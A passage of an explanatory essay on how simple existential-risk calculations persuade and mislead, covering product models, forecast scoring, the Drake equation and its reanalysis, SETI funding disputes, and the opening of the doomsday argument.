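# How simple back-of-envelope existential risk models persuade and mislead

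## What is a back-of-envelope model of existential risk, and how can one be judged?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction alone would be too narrow a definition, because some disasters would leave survivors but permanently ruin humanity's prospects. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives two examples, a nuclear war after which advanced civilization never re-emerges and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world.

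A back-of-envelope model is a calculation with few inputs, several of them guesses, that a person can do by hand. Physics teachers use such calculations to train students in estimation, often naming them after Enrico Fermi, who could get close to the right answer with hardly any data. People who study existential risk use them because they often have little else, since human extinction has no past frequency to count. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of such disasters, across 13 kinds of hazard. Of the sources behind those claims, 45 percent relied at least in part on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

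Four well-known calculations differ widely in subject and arithmetic. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilization remains detectable. It bears on human survival because one proposed explanation for why we have detected no other civilizations is that they tend to destroy themselves. The doomsday argument derives the probability that humanity will end soon from a person's place in the sequence of all humans who will ever live, without using any information about wars, diseases or machines.

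In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and other scientists estimated that smoke from burning cities would darken and chill the continents after a nuclear war, an effect now called nuclear winter. They used a computer for the last step, but they estimated the quantity of smoke from a short chain of rough factors. People estimate the risk from AI either by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps (someone builds a very capable system, people lose control of it, the loss is permanent) or by just reporting a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal plots AI experts' answers to a question about extinction within five years. The answers range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

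### Putting a number on something that has never happened

Most everyday risk figures come from counting past cases. To estimate how likely a driver is to crash, an insurer looks at the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use this example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and suggest that choosing different records might change the insurer's estimate by about 20 percent, which the insurer can tolerate. Among existential risks, asteroid impacts are the easiest to estimate this way, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is relevant to the main unknowns, which are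 whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

Without a reference class, a probability expresses a degree of belief. Bostrom accepts this. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because nobody at the time could be sure and people have to decide with the knowledge they have.

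A prior is the probability that a person gives to a claim before taking the evidence into account. Suppose two people watch a coin land heads five times in a row. Beforehand, one thought there was a 1 percent chance that the coin had two heads, and the other thought there was a 10 percent chance. Five heads are 32 times as likely from a two-headed coin as from a fair one, so the first person should now think the chance is 24 percent and the second 78 percent. After twenty heads, both should be above 99.9 percent, and their different priors would hardly matter. Researchers studying existential risk have little evidence to work with, which is why Beard and colleagues call priors disproportionately important in that field.

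Probabilities enter decisions through expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens, so a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 lives has an expected loss of 10 lives. If the loss is the whole human future, the average loss can be so large that small changes in a guessed probability change the expected loss enormously. Greaves notes that many writers in the field conclude that anything that reduces the probability even slightly could plausibly have very high expected value.

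### What multiplication does to guesses

Many of these calculations are product models, which multiply a chain of factors or conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance of one step given that the earlier steps have already happened. If a catastrophe needs six steps and an analyst gives each a probability of 0.5, the product is 0.0156, or 1.6 percent. A colleague who gives each step 0.7 gets 11.8 percent. Their small disagreement about each step produces a more than sevenfold difference in the final estimate.

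| Probability given to each of six steps | Probability of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 0.6 | 4.7% |
| 0.7 | 11.8% |
| 0.8 | 26.2% |
| 0.9 | 53.1% |

Sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time to see how much the answer moves, shows only part of this. Raising a single step from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the total from 1.6 to 2.2 percent, which looks like a small change. The total changes much more when someone shifts every step in the same direction, as a generally hopeful or gloomy person is likely to do.

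In 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination by multiplying six factors of 0.5, one for each stage of the contest Trump had to survive. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later acknowledged that his reasoning was wrong, though the upset alone does not refute the forecast, since events given a 2 percent chance should happen about one time in fifty. titotal, who retells the story, thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages, because a candidate strong enough to get through the early ones is probably strong enough for the later ones too. If Silver had kept 0.5 for each of the first three stages and given a candidate who survived them a 0.9 chance at each of the other three, his estimate would have been 9 percent.

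Even so, titotal does not advise against splitting a prediction into steps. An event that needs several things to go a certain way is less likely than one that needs a single thing, and a forecaster who forgot this would have overrated many short-lived candidates before Trump. The opposite error is to forget that a chain describes only one route. If a second, independent route to the same catastrophe also has a probability of 1.6 percent, the total is 3.1 percent, but a forecaster could not tell from the first chain that the second was missing.

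Every input so far has been a point estimate, a single number that stands in for an uncertain quantity. An input can instead be a probability distribution, a range of possible values with a weight on each. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a toy example to show how much the choice can matter. In it, the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each known only to lie between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to the midpoint, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it holds none is roughly 4 in 10^44 (a one followed by 44 zeros).

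Sandberg and colleagues then had a computer draw each factor at random from its range, many times. The galaxy was empty in 21 percent of the draws. The average number of civilizations is still 100, since the average of each factor has not changed, but a minority of crowded galaxies accounts for much of that average. In other draws, a few factors are all close to zero, which puts the product below one in 100 billion. An empty galaxy would astonish someone who used only the midpoints, but not someone who included the uncertainty in the calculation.

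False precision means stating a number more exactly, or with a narrower range, than the evidence supports. Writing "1.56 percent" at the end of six guesses is a mild case. Beard and colleagues describe a severe one, in which researchers on two sides of a dispute put their numbers into the same simple model of a pandemic that starts from laboratory work on influenza. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million, which a reader of only one of the papers would not have known. Vague definitions can produce the same effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that two people's extinction probabilities may differ because they have different time horizons or safeguards in mind, so the figures alone don't show what they disagree about.

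The calculation itself may also be wrong, however carefully its author handles the inputs. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe, if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

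Model uncertainty is the chance that the calculation itself is wrong, as distinct from uncertainty about its inputs. Widening the ranges on six steps doesn't account for a seventh that nobody thought of. Suppose the six-step model gives a 1.6 percent chance of catastrophe, but its author admits a 10 percent chance that the model is flawed. If it is flawed, the author guesses, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. The total is then 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 20, or about 3.4 percent, and more than half of that comes from the case where the model is flawed.

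### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast in the ordinary way

Weather forecasters can check their calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Their calibration is good if, for example, rain falls on about 30 percent of the days to which they gave a 30 percent chance of rain. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used accuracy scores to identify superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. But Beard and colleagues report that the superforecasters' success diminished significantly on questions more than twelve months ahead.

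Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way. Sagan remarked that apocalyptic predictions are not open to experimental verification, "at least not more than once". If extinction happens, nobody will be left to record that a forecaster was right. If it doesn't, survival is consistent with a forecast of 0.1, 5 or 60 percent, and refutes only a forecast that extinction was certain.

Ordinary scoring rules add to the problem, because they favor the lowest forecast whenever humanity survives. The Brier rule penalizes the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a version in which 0 is the best score and 2 the worst. If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave extinction 5 percent scores 0.005 and one who gave it zero scores 0, whatever the true risk was. In a comment relayed by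 a reader of the forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a user of the forecasting site Metaculus half-jokingly concluded that everyone should enter the lowest possible probability, since nobody will care about the score if humanity goes extinct.

Such sites host the question anyway. The user jzima (2017) posed it directly on Metaculus in *Human extinction by 2100*. The forecast stood at 1 percent in October 2025, and the question is due to resolve on 2 January 2100. Good Judgment Open more candidly posted *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022) with a notice that forecasts "will not be scored".

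Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record on other questions cannot validate a forecast of extinction, and they illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never states a figure below 1 percent. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which is relatively sensitive to errors about rare events, each would need to make roughly a hundred million forecasts for a 95 percent chance that their scores would show the forecaster without this floor to be better. Under the Brier rule, each would need to make about a trillion. A record of forecasting elections therefore could not show whether someone's 1 percent estimate for extinction should have been one in a million.

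Karger and colleagues propose two ways to recover some feedback. Forecasters can predict early indicators that resolve within a few years, and separate teams can predict each other's long-range judgments and be scored within days. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the early indicators' relevance to extinction is debatable, and that agreement with other good forecasters is only a proxy for being right.

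### Three tests

Accuracy is only one of the things people want from a forecast, even in meteorology, where the outcome is known the next day. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished whether a forecast matches what the forecaster really believes, whether it matches what then happens, and whether it benefits the people who act on it. A forecast can easily be accurate without being useful, or useful without being accurate, and the forecast-verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, gives an example of each. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but at the wrong spots scores poorly, yet it may be very valuable to the forecaster who has to warn the public. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right but of little use.

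Models of existential risk need a similar separation, and three tests between them cover most of what one could want from such a model.

The prediction test is whether the forecast came true or, when the final outcome cannot be used, whether an intermediate forecast did. A chain of reasoning that ends in extinction usually includes steps that people can measure, such as how many stars have planets, how high smoke rises, or when an AI system first manages a given task. A correct forecast of one step supports that step but provides little evidence for the steps after it.

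A model passes the factor test if it names the factors that matter. In *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008) lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, including guiding data collection and bringing out core uncertainties. Epstein notes that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but does not let anyone predict when or where the next one will occur. Epstein also argues that anyone who imagines how a war or an epidemic would unfold is already running a model with hidden assumptions, and that writing the assumptions down lets other people vary them and see what follows. Silver's six stages do better on this test than the 2 percent estimate did, because the stages were real obstacles, though the model lacked the connection between them.

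The decision test is whether people who used the model decided better than they would have without it. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to Beard and colleagues, argues that analysts should design their work to support decisions, not merely as an academic exercise. This test is the hardest to apply because it requires judging what people would otherwise have done. It can also conflict with accuracy. The CAWCR guide allows that when missing an event has serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, deliberately forecasting it too often may be justified. For existential risk, however, Karger and colleagues want forecasters to report what they believe and policymakers to weigh the consequences of each kind of error afterwards, since researchers who inflate their numbers for a good cause risk their long-run credibility.

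A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A calculation that gets the date of a disaster badly wrong might still lead to funding for work on a danger that governments had neglected. A sound calculation might change nothing because nobody able to act on it reads it. Murphy reported that even in weather forecasting, the relation between the quality of forecasts and their value is nonlinear, and that a forecast that is better on some measures of quality may be worth less to its users.

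## What did the Drake equation get right, and where did it mislead?

The Drake equation, the oldest of the four calculations, began as the agenda for a meeting. In 1960 the American astronomer Frank Drake used a radio telescope in Green Bank, West Virginia, to listen for artificial signals from two nearby stars. He detected none in about 150 hours, but the attempt attracted so much attention that an officer of the National Academy of Sciences encouraged him to convene researchers to discuss whether such searches were worthwhile. About a dozen, including Sagan, met in November 1961. Drake told Science News, in *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, that he had wanted to understand what governs the number of detectable civilizations and to see if he could quantify it. His daughter recalls in National Geographic's *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions for the Drake equation* that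 he also needed to justify the search to the leading scientists he had invited.

### Seven topics, multiplied together

Drake wrote down what a searcher would need to know and saw that the items formed a product:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of civilizations in the Milky Way whose signals we could detect. R is the number of suitable stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of them with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. fl is the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears, fi is the fraction of life-bearing planets on which intelligence evolves, and fc is the fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable technology. L is the average number of years a civilization stays detectable.

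The SETI (search for extraterrestrial intelligence) Institute's *Drake Equation* repeats Drake's comparison with counting students. A university that admits 1,000 students a year to four-year degrees has about 4,000 students. In the same way, the first six factors give the number of new civilizations per year, and multiplying by L gives the number present at any time.

According to the institute, the Green Bank attendees settled on about one new civilization a year. The guesses listed in Wikisage's *Drake equation* are a little lower, and accounts of the meeting differ on some of the factors. Two years later, Sagan (1963) published a full set of values in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*. The table compares the Green Bank and Sagan values with the ranges that Sandberg and colleagues used in 2018.

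| Factor | Green Bank, 1961 | Sagan, 1963 | Sandberg and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, stars per year | 1 | 10 | 1 to 100 |
| fp, fraction with planets | 0.2 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne, habitable planets per system | 1 to 5 | 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl, fraction with life | 1 | 1 | almost 0 to 1 |
| fi, fraction with intelligence | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc, fraction detectable | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 |
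| L, years | 1,000 to 100 million | 10 million | 100 to 10 billion |
| N, civilizations | 20 to 50 million | 1 million | median 0.32, mean 27 million |

### Which guesses astronomers have checked

In 1961, astronomers had a fair measurement of the star formation rate but little data on the Drake equation's other terms. The only planetary system they knew was our own. They have since found thousands of others, and the SETI Institute judges that the 1961 group's guesses about how many stars have planets, and how many planets per system are habitable, were within a factor of two or three of modern estimates.

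Even the astronomical factors depend on what one counts. In *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, Prantzos (2013) includes only stars fairly close to the Sun in mass. Ten stars form in an average year, and about a tenth of them qualify. Prantzos gives about 13 percent of those a suitable planet, so a new habitable planet appears roughly once a decade. The astrophysicist Adam Frank, whose book was reviewed by Centauri Dreams, assumes that one star in five has a planet where liquid water could exist. At ten stars a year, that gives two habitable planets annually, about twenty times Prantzos's rate.

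Nobody has measured the other four factors. Life, intelligence and technology have one known example each, and we could not have found ourselves on a planet where any of them had failed to appear. We have no example for L, the length of time a civilization stays detectable, because our own is still detectable.

Published estimates of N consequently range from 3 in 10,000 to 100 million, according to Sandberg and colleagues. Critics, later including the novelist Michael Crichton, faulted the whole exercise for including factors that can't be measured. Prantzos calls the game of assigning plausible values "rather meaningless", but thinks the equation is extremely useful as a framework for educated guesses. That seems right. Astronomers, chemists and biologists could see from the equation what each of them could contribute, and the astronomers went on to supply their part.

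The list of factors was still incomplete. Zubrin (2018), in *Mistakes in the Drake Equation*, objects that the equation lets each solar system produce a civilization only once. If a war or an asteroid destroyed humanity, other mammals might evolve comparable abilities within tens of millions of years, which is a short time in the life of a star. Zubrin first puts ordinary guesses into Drake's formula, with L at 50,000 years, and gets 400 civilizations. He then supposes that two billion planets have mature biospheres, each of which produces a new technological species every 20 million years, and with the same L he gets 5 million. Some of the increase comes from more favorable inputs, but the example shows how much model uncertainty can change an answer even when L stays fixed. Zubrin also notes that civilizations might spread from star to star, which Drake's seven factors don't account for.

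### From counting civilizations to predicting extinction

If one detectable civilization arises in the galaxy each year, the number that exist at any time (N) equals the average number of years each remains detectable (L). Drake came to favor 10,000 for both. The equation therefore links how many civilizations we might find to how long civilizations survive, and people quickly noticed this link during the Cold War.

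The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner was pessimistic. Time reported that he calculated there were perhaps ten civilizations within 1,000 light-years, and that he thought many others had ended through scientific warfare or the physical and mental decay an easy life might bring. He also expected advice on avoiding self-destruction to be among the first things one civilization would tell another.

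Sagan used the same equation to reach a more hopeful conclusion. He reasoned that a civilization either destroys itself within about a century of learning to communicate or learns to live with itself and lasts more than 100 million years. The galaxy would hold fewer than ten civilizations if all destroyed themselves and more than ten million if all survived. Sagan guessed that at least a few percent survive, which was enough for an average lifetime (L) of ten million years and a million civilizations. The Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii, who wrote a 1966 book on the subject with Sagan, accepted about the same total. According to *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018), all three men concluded that the precision of the answer depended mainly on L.

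Drake used to show lecture audiences how one large value can dominate the average L. He asked everyone to write down an estimate and then calculated the mean. Suppose that 90 people in a hundred write 100 years, nine write 2,000, and one writes a billion. The mean is about ten million years, and almost all of it comes from the billion-year estimate. If civilizations' lifetimes vary in the same way, the galaxy could be full of civilizations even if nine in ten destroy themselves almost at once.

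The argument about extinction works backwards through the equation, from the fact that we have found nobody to the conclusion that L must be small. Its best-known form goes back to a lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, when Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. Prantzos found a forerunner in a French book from 1686, in which a marchioness doubts that the Moon has inhabitants because they would already have visited us.

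The Fermi paradox assumes that other civilizations exist, that ours is typical and not the first, and that travel between stars is not too difficult for civilizations slightly more advanced than ours. Most estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy are around ten million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age, so somebody should have arrived by now. Since nobody has, at least one premise is false. One possible explanation is that civilizations die before they can travel between stars.

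The economist Robin Hanson called the missing step the Great Filter, meaning something that all but prevents dead matter from developing into a civilization that lasts and spreads. Where the filter lies matters for human survival. If the hard step was the origin of life or of intelligence, our ancestors have already passed it, but if it comes after the invention of radio, it is still ahead of us. In that case, Bostrom has pointed out, it might be a technology that nearly every advanced civilization discovers and that nearly always destroys the civilization that discovers it.

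Sotos, a physician, built a model of such a filter. It replaces L with E, the number of people or governments able to end civilization, and P, the probability that each of them does so in a given year. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(E × y), so the median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P) years. Sotos puts E at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia, but biotechnology could raise it enormously. To estimate how far, he counted the names on papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 and found more than 1.5 million, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers.

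If a million people in a civilization become able to destroy it, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of doing so, the civilization's median survival is about 700 years. After 56,000 years, only one civilization in 10^24 would still be communicating, and the observable universe has about 10^24 stars. Sotos offers this as a filter strong enough to explain why we have detected no other civilizations.

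The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on every civilization facing the same constant hazard. If one civilization in a thousand found a defense that made its yearly risk a million times smaller, nearly all of those civilizations would last 56,000 years. About one civilization in a thousand would then survive, and the filter would shrink from 24 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to 3. The model is a reasonable warning about what happens when many people can cause a catastrophe, but a much weaker explanation of an empty sky. Sandberg and colleagues argue that any such explanation must be extremely reliable, because the paradox would remain even if 99 percent of civilizations destroyed themselves.

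People still make this inference. In 2026, the Starlust article *Scientists think advanced civilizations like ours may not last long* reported that two researchers had estimated from the lack of contact that advanced civilizations last about 5,000 years. But inferring a lifespan from silence requires assuming that civilizations arise fairly often.

### Why an average of 100 can mean an empty galaxy

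Sandberg and colleagues challenged that assumption. In their nine-factor example, replacing each factor's midpoint with random draws left the average at 100 civilizations but raised the chance of an empty galaxy from almost nothing to 21 percent. The increase comes from how that chance depends on N, the number of civilizations.

If N is the expected number of civilizations in the galaxy, and each star independently has a very small chance of hosting one, the probability that the galaxy has none is almost exactly e^−N, where e is about 2.718.

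| Expected number, N | Probability of an empty galaxy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 in 10^44 |
| 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 99% |

Someone who enters midpoints into the Drake equation calculates a single N and then e^−N, the chance that the galaxy is empty. When N is uncertain, the right figure is the average of e^−N over all the values N might have, which can be vastly larger. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that N is 125 and a 20 percent chance that it is zero. The average N is 100, and e^−100 is practically zero, but the chance that the galaxy is empty is 20 percent. High values of N can't offset the low ones, because the chance of emptiness is already close to zero once N exceeds ten or so.

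The nine-factor case is a smoother version of the same pattern. N can be as high as 51,200, but only about 18 percent of draws exceed 100, and half give fewer than nine civilizations. About a quarter give an N below 1, and those draws account for most of the 21 percent chance of an empty galaxy.

Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with real estimates, in two ways. In the first, they collected the values that earlier authors had given each factor, picked one at random for each, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. Of the published estimates of N, 64 percent were above 100, which, taken at face value, makes an empty galaxy practically impossible. The recombined estimates had a median of 100 and a mean of 53 million, but N was below 1 in 30 percent of cases. In 10 percent, it was below one in ten billion, low enough to make us alone in the observable universe.

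Their second analysis used the ranges in the last column of the table of factors, which represent their own judgment of what scientists know. It gave a 52 percent probability that N was below 1 and a 38 percent probability that N was below one in ten billion. The mean was still 27 million, but the median was 0.32, so an optimist and a pessimist could each quote a figure from the same calculation.

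Sandberg and colleagues are careful to add that these figures describe the state of our knowledge and don't establish that we are alone.

### How much depends on the origin of life

Most of the uncertainty in the second analysis comes from the origin of life, which Sandberg and colleagues treat as a chemical accident that happens at some rate per unit of volume and time in suitable material. The time available might be anywhere from ten million to ten billion years, a range of three orders of magnitude. The volume could vary by 20 or more orders of magnitude, since the right conditions might exist throughout an ocean or only in thin films near hot rock. The rate is the least certain of all. If life began when many parts came together by chance, the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of parts, so an error of a few dozen parts changes it by many orders of magnitude.

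The paper illustrates this with proteins. A moderately large protein would need more than 10^200 times the age of the universe to find its folded shape by random search. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution shaped them to do so, but there was no evolution before life began.

Sandberg and colleagues summarize the uncertainty about how often life begins on a habitable planet as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on one origin per planet with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This curve gives about a 42 percent probability that life begins less than once per ten billion habitable planets.

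The 52 percent chance that N is below 1 comes mostly from the curve for the origin of life. Half of that curve lies below one origin per planet, and because the curve is so wide, nearly all of that half is too low for the other factors to make up for it. When the calculation is rerun with life certain on every habitable planet and the other six ranges unchanged, the chance falls to about 10 percent. With a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude instead of 50, it is about 31 percent. The 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe is even more sensitive. It would drop to zero if life were certain, because the lowest values of the other six factors multiply to one in 100,000, and N would have to fall to about one in ten billion for us to be alone.

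Sandberg and colleagues set every factor except the most uncertain one to the most optimistic value in the literature, and the chance that N is below 1 was still 41 percent. Moving the middle of the uncertain factor's distribution up by ten orders of magnitude also made little difference. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how wide that distribution is. Any model that multiplies factors together, including models of AI risk, behaves the same way if one factor is this uncertain.

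A standard deviation of 50 may be too large, but justifying a narrow curve would take a theory of how life began, and there isn't one. One argument for a narrower curve is that life appeared early in Earth's history, which suggests that it starts easily. Sagan relied on this in 1963, and even thought that life had probably begun at least twice in our solar system. The usual reply is that intelligent observers need a long time to evolve, so they would probably find an early start in their own planet's past even if life were extremely rare. Drake remained impressed by laboratory experiments that make the precursors of life from common ingredients, but precursors are far from a cell, and nobody has measured the odds of the remaining steps. Without a theory of how life began, the modest conclusion that an empty galaxy is a serious possibility is much safer than the figure of 52 percent.

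Another objection is that the calculation treats the factors as unrelated, although life might spread between planets or a single burst of radiation might sterilize many at once. Sandberg and colleagues tested both cases and found modest effects. According to the SETI Institute, Drake also objected that replacing single values with distributions is unnecessary and changes nothing essential in the equation. He was right about the equation as an agenda, but using single values to estimate the chance that nobody is out there gives an error of more than 42 orders of magnitude in the toy example.

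Frank and the astronomer Woody Sullivan had tried another way around the unknown factors, dropping L and asking whether any other civilization has ever existed. With about 10^22 habitable planets in the observable universe, they calculated that we are the only one in cosmic history if the odds per planet are worse than about one in 10^22. This threshold doesn't show whether the true odds are above or below it. The New York Times nonetheless ran Frank's article in 2016 under the headline "Yes, There Have Been Aliens", which its editors had chosen. The reviewer at Centauri Dreams admired the result and wrote that death by lightning in a given year is a thousand trillion times more likely than our being the only civilization ever. A commenter replied that the comparison mistakes the threshold for a probability. The bell curve of Sandberg and colleagues puts about a third of the probability on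 life starting on fewer than one in 10^22 planets, before considering whether that life becomes intelligent.

### Does silence tell us anything about our own future?

The 30 and 52 percent figures are estimates made before considering any evidence from the sky. Sandberg and colleagues then calculated how several kinds of failure to detect alien civilizations should change the 52 percent figure.

| Evidence taken into account | Probability that N is below 1 | Median L, in years |
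|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 1,000,000 |
| No signal from 1,000 stars | 53% | 860,000 |
| No civilization within 59 light-years | 57% | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 900,000 |
| No sign that anyone settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 1,000,000 |

Radio silence so far is weak evidence against the existence of other civilizations. If the galaxy has a million civilizations, as Sagan estimated, one star in 100,000 has one, so Drake's first search, which covered two stars, had at best a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. The absence of visitors is stronger evidence, but only if travel between stars is possible and somebody would have made the trip.

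In every row, the median for L falls by a factor of about two at most, while the median for the origin of life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37. To see why, suppose L is either 1,000 years or ten million, with equal odds, and one civilization a year arises if life is common. A search that would miss 1,000 civilizations but detect ten million finds nothing. If we know that life is common, L must be 1,000 years. But suppose there is also an even chance that life is so rare that the galaxy would be empty whatever the lifetime. There are then four equally likely combinations before the search. Finding nothing rules out only the one in which life is common and the lifetime is long. Two of the remaining three have the short lifetime, so its probability rises only from 50 to 67 percent.

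Silence generally lowers our estimate of whichever factor had the most room to be low. The probability of life originating has far more room to be low than L, the length of time a civilization stays detectable, so Sandberg and colleagues conclude that an empty sky is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. They found that this would change if fc, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, turned out to be radically uncertain, or if scientists could narrow their uncertainty about the steps already behind us to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding that life had begun independently on Mars, for example, would make a very rare origin of life much harder to believe, and silence would then be a worse sign for us.

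This removes one argument for pessimism, but it doesn't show that humanity is safe. The arguments based on nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, including the near-term part of Sotos's model, are as strong as before.

### How both sides used the numbers to argue about money

Supporters of searches used high estimates of N from the beginning. Scientific American's *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* opened with the claim that more advanced civilizations almost certainly exist, and that the probabilities of locating one "call for a substantial effort". It showed Cyclops, a proposed array of 1,500 radio antennas that was never built. Each antenna would have been 100 meters across, and the estimated cost of the array was around $10 billion.

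Opponents of NASA's planned search for extraterrestrial intelligence used the Fermi paradox against it. In 1978 Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin gave the search his Golden Fleece award for wasteful spending, and Congress removed the money. NASA continued on a small scale, and in July 1981 Proxmire proposed an amendment to end that too. His speech, which Cosmic Search reprinted in its *Letters* (1982), relied on the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that beings able to send signals would also have developed interstellar travel and would already be here. Proxmire saw an "excellent chance" that no such beings exist and put the cost of a full search at $50.9 million or more over ten years. The senators managing the bill for both parties accepted the amendment. The magazine's editor replied that a civilization with its own Senator Proxmire would never have launched its probes, which would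 explain why none had arrived.

The joke contains a fair criticism, since Tipler's argument depends on a guess about what every civilization would choose to do. But Proxmire's doubt about aliens was not unreasonable, and it comes close to what Sandberg and colleagues later calculated. His argument was weak where it moved from doubt to a ban. A funder needs to know the chance that a particular search would succeed, what success would be worth, and the cost. A 50 percent chance that the galaxy is empty only halves the chance of success. Confidence that N is a million doesn't justify funding a search by itself either, because a survey of 1,000 stars would have at most about a 1 percent chance of finding anyone.

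The better case for searching did not need a value of N. *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a petition signed by Sagan and 68 others and published in *Science* in 1982, asked for a program costing as little as a few million dollars a year. It said the program would be more than a million times as thorough as all earlier searches together, and that even a negative result would have profound implications. *Cosmic Search* had made a similar case after Proxmire's first attack, comparing the $2 million annual cost with a NASA budget about 3,000 times larger.

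Sagan also went to see Proxmire and persuaded him to drop his opposition, and NASA's search resumed. A Planetary Society account, reposted as *Proxmire has gone to the Golden Fleece in the sky*, praises the senator for yielding to an intellectual argument, which the writer thought rare in a politician. NASA began a full-time survey in October 1992. Less than a year later, another senator, Richard Bryan of Nevada, persuaded Congress to end it, complaining that millions of dollars had not produced "a single little green fellow". Scientific American's *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again* attributes part of the trouble to a "giggle factor" that leads people to confuse the search with UFOs. Private donors took over, including the investor Yuri Milner, who pledged $100 million over ten years for a program whose instruments include a newer telescope at Green Bank.

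## Does the doomsday argument predict anything?

The Drake equation needs seven inputs, some of which astronomers can measure. Defenders of the doomsday argument think one input, such as the number of people who have lived so far, is enough to say something about when humanity will end. The name "doomsday argument" covers two separate calculations. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the older one in the early 1980s but didn't publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie put it in print in 1989, according to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*. It uses a person's birth rank, meaning their place in the order of all human births. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the other in 1993. His rule forecasts how much longer a thing will last from its present age alone, and he has applied it to Broadway musicals as well as to the human race. Gott's rule has a long record of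 tests, but the birth-rank argument has none, so it depends entirely on its reasoning.

### Your place in the order of births

Gott (2007) adapts an example of Leslie's in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You pick an urn without knowing which it is, draw a ball at random, and get number 7. The chance of drawing a 7 is 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in 1,000 from the large one. If the two urns were equally likely before the draw, the small one is now 100 times as likely as the large one.

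Carter and Leslie treat being born as a similar draw. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose for simplicity that humanity will end after a total of either 200 billion or 20 trillion births. At roughly 130 million births a year, it would reach the smaller total in a little under 800 years and the larger in about 150,000 years. Suppose also that, based on the ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and asteroids, you give the smaller total a prior of 5 percent.

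Now take your birth rank into account. If you count yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, your chance of having exactly your rank is 1 in 200 billion if the smaller total is right and 1 in 20 trillion if the larger one is. The rank is therefore 100 times as likely on the smaller total, and the probability of the smaller total becomes

(0.05 × 100) / (0.05 × 100 + 0.95) = 5 / 5.95 = 84 percent.

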